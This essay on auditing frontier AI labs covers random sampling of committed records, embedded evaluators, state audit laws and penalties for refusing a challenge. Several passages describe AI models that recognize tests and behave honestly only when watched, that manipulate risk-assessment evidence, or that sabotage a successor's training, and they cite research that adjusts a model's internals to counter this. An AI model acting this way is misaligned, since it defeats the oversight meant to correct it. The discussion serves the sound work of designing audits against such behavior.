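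A rough calculation shows how much weaker an audit could be if the model recognizes the tests. Suppose a model never deceives anyone when it recognizes a test, and the auditor runs 299 tests without finding any deception. If the model recognized none of them, the auditor could be 95% confident that it deceives people in fewer than 1% of similar situations. If it recognized 43%, only about 170 tests would be informative, and the limit would rise to about 1.7%. If it recognized 95%, about 15 would be informative, and the limit would be 18%. If it recognized every test, the audit would provide no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test.

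Auditors can avoid part of the problem by examining real work. If the lab commits to records of what the model did for customers and staff, a beacon can later pick conversations that took place before anyone knew which ones the auditor would read. The model then has no special test to recognize. If the auditor opened 2,995 of these conversations and found no deception, the lab could claim a deception rate below 0.1% for that period. This seems a better basis for a claim about honesty than artificial tests, although it would expose many private conversations.

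Such an audit would still miss some of the deception that matters most. A successful lie may leave a transcript in which nothing looks wrong. The model may also never have had a chance to do something like sabotage its successor's training, so a clean record would not show that it would refuse. The RSP says that Anthropic cannot give guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It also warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so a misaligned model could manipulate the evidence. If the model distorted a result before the lab committed to it, the lab would be committing to the distorted result.

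Tools that examine or change a model's internal activity may help here. One research team trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. A lab could commit to a model's weights and let an auditor try similar adjustments on that model. But the method may not work on a model that developed this behavior without being deliberately trained to.

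### What a lab can no longer deny

Even if a commitment cannot prove that a model is honest or that a lab will keep a promise, it limits what the lab can later deny. After an accident, the lab could not pass off a safer model as the one it had tested, or a rewritten internal warning as the original. If it had kept the committed weights, investigators could run that model under the conditions that led to the accident.

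The reply is largely right, and the dispute over Anthropic's pause promise supports it. Because the old policy was public and dated, critics could quote it, and Anthropic could not deny what it had written and had to explain the change openly. But a lab can still argue about what a fixed text meant, and Williams and Freund note that people still disagree about how strong the promise was.

This benefit also comes late. An investigation can establish who knew what and help prevent the next accident, but it would be little help after a catastrophe that nobody could reverse. The prospect of an investigation may still deter a lab if the lab expects someone to make it open the records.

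Labs might also respond by recording less. A lab that knows investigators may later read its measurements has a reason not to take any that could look bad, just as Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold when crossing it was expensive. To prevent this, the lab could commit to a schedule of measurements, such as a monthly estimate of how much its models speed up its own research, and a missing month would count as a failure.

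## Who issues the challenge, and what happens if the lab refuses?

A missing measurement counts as a failure only if somebody notices the gap and is free to say so. A randomness beacon can pick transcript 4,417, but it cannot demand the file, read it, or tell the public that the lab would not hand it over. An auditor has to do that, and would need the power to:

1. settle in advance which records the lab must commit to, and how often
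2. make the lab open whatever the beacon picks
3. read the opened items in full, rerun them where that helps, and question the people who produced them
4. publish the result without the lab's approval, including the number of items it refused to open
5. take a refusal to somebody who can make it costly

In September 2026, outside evaluators asked for much of this in a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that the signers, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, wanted the same access as a lab's own risk assessors, a direct line to the board, freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation. The line to the board would help when a manager refuses a challenge, because directors can overrule the manager. The reported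 demands do not include having labs commit to their records in advance.

### What the labs have agreed to

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and internal-tool access similar to that of its own risk teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

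This is a clear improvement on earlier terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Anthropic could veto all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. It did remove most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for which METR had far more access. An evaluator with more access to secrets has more that a lab will want to remove, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a lab is.

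METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information for that assessment. METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A random audit could still be useful despite heavy redaction if the auditor kept similar rights. The public mainly needs to know how many items the lab committed to, how many the beacon picked, how many the lab opened and how many failed. The contract should bar the lab from redacting those numbers.

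With employee-like access, METR's staff can presumably pick records at random. But the reported terms do not require Anthropic to commit to the records first, so METR would be sampling whatever the files contain on the day it looks.

Anthropic's newer evaluators have weaker rights. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic reviews and approves these evaluators' reports while the evaluators learn how its models work. A lab with that power could refuse to open a file and then stop the auditor from disclosing the refusal.

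OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They publish independently, each within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope could matter more than the redactions. If it leaves out internal use of a model, nobody is entitled to request those records, so OpenAI never has to refuse. A delay could also let OpenAI release a model before an unwelcome report about it appears. Assessors could at least publish a salted hash of each report on the day they finish it, so that readers can later check whether the text changed during the delay.

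The widest and vaguest arrangement is the White House accord on AI safety that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* on December 6 that all six had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They also promised minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. If the companies keep to this timetable, some auditors will be hired a month before the standards are in place, and could use that month to settle which records the lab has to commit to.

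| Arrangement | Can the auditor pick records at random? | Does the lab fix the records first? | Can the lab block a report of a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, using its own access | Not under the reported terms | It has no veto, but it decides what fits the redaction categories |
| Anthropic's newer evaluators | Unclear | Not under the reported terms | Yes, if it withholds its sign-off |
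| OpenAI's four assessors | Unclear, and only within the agreed scope | Not under the reported terms | It can redact confidential details and ask for a delay |
| Auditors under the accord | The published deadlines leave this open | The published deadlines leave this open | The published deadlines leave this open |

### What state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the idea behind the law is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

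SB 53 does not require an outside audit, though a large developer must say how far outside evaluators were involved. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the lab that would gain $20 million by cheating, a single penalty of that size is a sufficient deterrent only if the chance of being caught is at least 20/21, or about 95%. (A lab would also lose some of its reputation, which may well matter more.)

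SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Dated commitments could help in applying this exception by showing what was in the lab's files when it made the statement. The law also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years. If the lab also committed to the full text, the state could confirm that the version it received was the original.

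Illinois goes further. Its SB 315 requires an independent audit of frontier developers every year and sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In California, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bans anyone outside it from selling AI audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. As the coalition describes them, none of these measures requires a lab to commit to its records before an audit. California's working groups could at least recommend this without a new law.

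### Levels of assurance

Audits differ so much in what the auditor can see that Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company says and examine the whole organization. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at level 4 could rule out any significant deception by the company.

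Commitments would help an auditor move up this scale, because anyone could check that the lab had not altered its records instead of taking its word for it. Commitments alone could not take an audit to level 4, since a lab can still deceive an auditor by leaving records out.

Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. This matters a great deal for random audits, because a lab could dismiss its auditor after an unfavorable draw and hire another to get a new sample, which is a form of grinding. To prevent this, the auditor could publicly register each engagement before the draw, and any successor would have to finish auditing the same sample.

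One proposal for enforcement is an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also keep the register.

### Good reasons to refuse

Some refusals are reasonable, because a transcript may contain a customer's medical history, a working recipe for a weapon or a lawyer's advice about a pending case. The auditor still can't take the lab's word for this, because a lab with something to hide would give the same reasons.

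Suppose the beacon picks 299 of the lab's 10,000 transcripts. The lab opens 291, all correctly graded, and refuses to open the other eight, citing privacy. If all 299 had been opened and found correct, the auditor could have been 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the grades were wrong. If the eight count as failures, as they do in NoCherry, that limit rises to about 4.8%. An honest lab therefore has a good reason to find someone who can read the eight transcripts.

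A neutral reader whom both sides accept, such as a doctor or a retired judge, could check the items and report only whether each one passes. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, is a partial precedent. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and METR assessed the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. The public learned whether METR thought the redactions were justified without seeing the redacted material.

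A sealed environment like Cankaya's works well for private conversations, where a program can check the grades without anyone reading the text. It works less well for legal advice, where someone has to judge whether the document is legal advice. Under Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that withholds a document as privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim. If they still disagree, a judge can read the document in private.

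The lab could also ask the auditor to replace an item, with the reason on record. This is the easiest solution but also the most dangerous. If 100 of the 10,000 grades are wrong and the auditor draws 100 transcripts, the lab escapes detection 36% of the time. If it can swap out any two of those transcripts without anyone checking its reasons, it escapes about 92% of the time. So a neutral reader has to see an item before the auditor agrees to replace it.

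Dealing with these items before the draw would be better still. The lab could mark, say, 400 transcripts as privileged when it commits, and the auditor would sample them separately. If a neutral lawyer read 59 of them at random and agreed with every mark, the auditor could be 95% confident that the lab had mislabeled fewer than 5% of the 400. This would prevent the lab from waiting to see which transcripts the beacon picked before claiming privilege.

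### What a refusal should cost

A lab with a bad record will refuse the challenge if the penalty for refusing is smaller than the penalty for failing. The penalty for an unexplained refusal therefore has to be at least as large as the penalty for the worst thing the record could plausibly show.

At present, a lab that refuses mostly risks embarrassment. Refusing to open a file is not a false statement under SB 53, and the accord's published deadlines include no penalty for a company that falls out with its auditor. A contract could go further by giving the lab two weeks to state a reason, having a neutral reader rule on it, and then counting the item as failed and reporting it to the independent board committee that the accord envisages. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, which would mean that a lab loses sales by refusing.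 A public commitment by the lab to open every selected item would also help, because a refusal would then break a dated promise.

### Who pays the auditor?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR comes close to this standard. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took no payment for its November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze data. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. Donations seem unlikely to pay for that kind of work at six companies year-round, let alone for a larger team.

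The usual alternative is for the company to pay its auditor. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, part of Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and Anthropic is paying it. According to a report Stan links to, Anthropic itself said this was not how it should work. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors have reputations to protect, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Andersen had a reputation to protect too, and that did not stop it from approving them.

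The labs also choose their auditors and have tried to influence how those auditors work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. An auditor who may work for only one lab at a time has more reason to keep that lab happy, though the labs' fear of leaks is understandable.

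A random draw removes some of the lab's influence as payer, because an auditor who wants to please the lab can't choose easy transcripts. The auditor can still grade leniently, so a second auditor could regrade part of the sample. California's registry would allow that auditor to be picked by beacon. Auditors could be paid from a levy on all the labs, so that no lab could cut off an auditor's income after a bad report. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

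### Is it enough to have someone inside?

One could argue that embedded auditors make commitments and random challenges unnecessary. An auditor who can ask an engineer in person what went wrong last month will learn things that no random sample would reveal.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. METR also had the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both versions could have been genuine, and an auditor who only checked hashes would have found nothing wrong.

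Others doubt that sampling addresses the main problem. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that reading random AI interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in the same article that auditors with a million documents but no access to people can't get anything done. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to the emphasis on verification because she thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. She thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

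These are good arguments for access, but access does not guarantee that past records are unchanged. METR's team began work on August 12. If its staff open a monitor's log from May, they see the version that exists in August. Somebody may have corrected it, shortened it to save space or rewritten it, and the engineer they ask may not know or may not say. If Anthropic had published a root over its logs every day in May, METR could check in a few seconds whether the log had changed since then.

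Commitments also protect the public from an auditor who grows too close to the lab. Chiodo worries that embedded auditors will go to staff drinks on Fridays and stop wanting to criticize their friends, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup invites "cultural capture". Cotra acknowledges that outside scientists generally have to trust that evaluators like METR are not lying. With a commitment, a second auditor could later open the same records and check whether the first described them fairly.

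Her point about vague claims is harder to answer, since a hash cannot make a claim precise. But a lab can commit to its raw logs before it knows which claims will matter. Investigators who think of a better question next year will need unaltered records from this year.

Embedded staff can in turn fill gaps that commitments leave, by finding out which systems produce logs, whether any of them produce records that the lab never commits to, and whether the engineers know of incidents that are missing from the list. A lab can start publishing roots before any embedded staff arrive. If it started in early December, an auditor hired on December 31 could check records from before it arrived.
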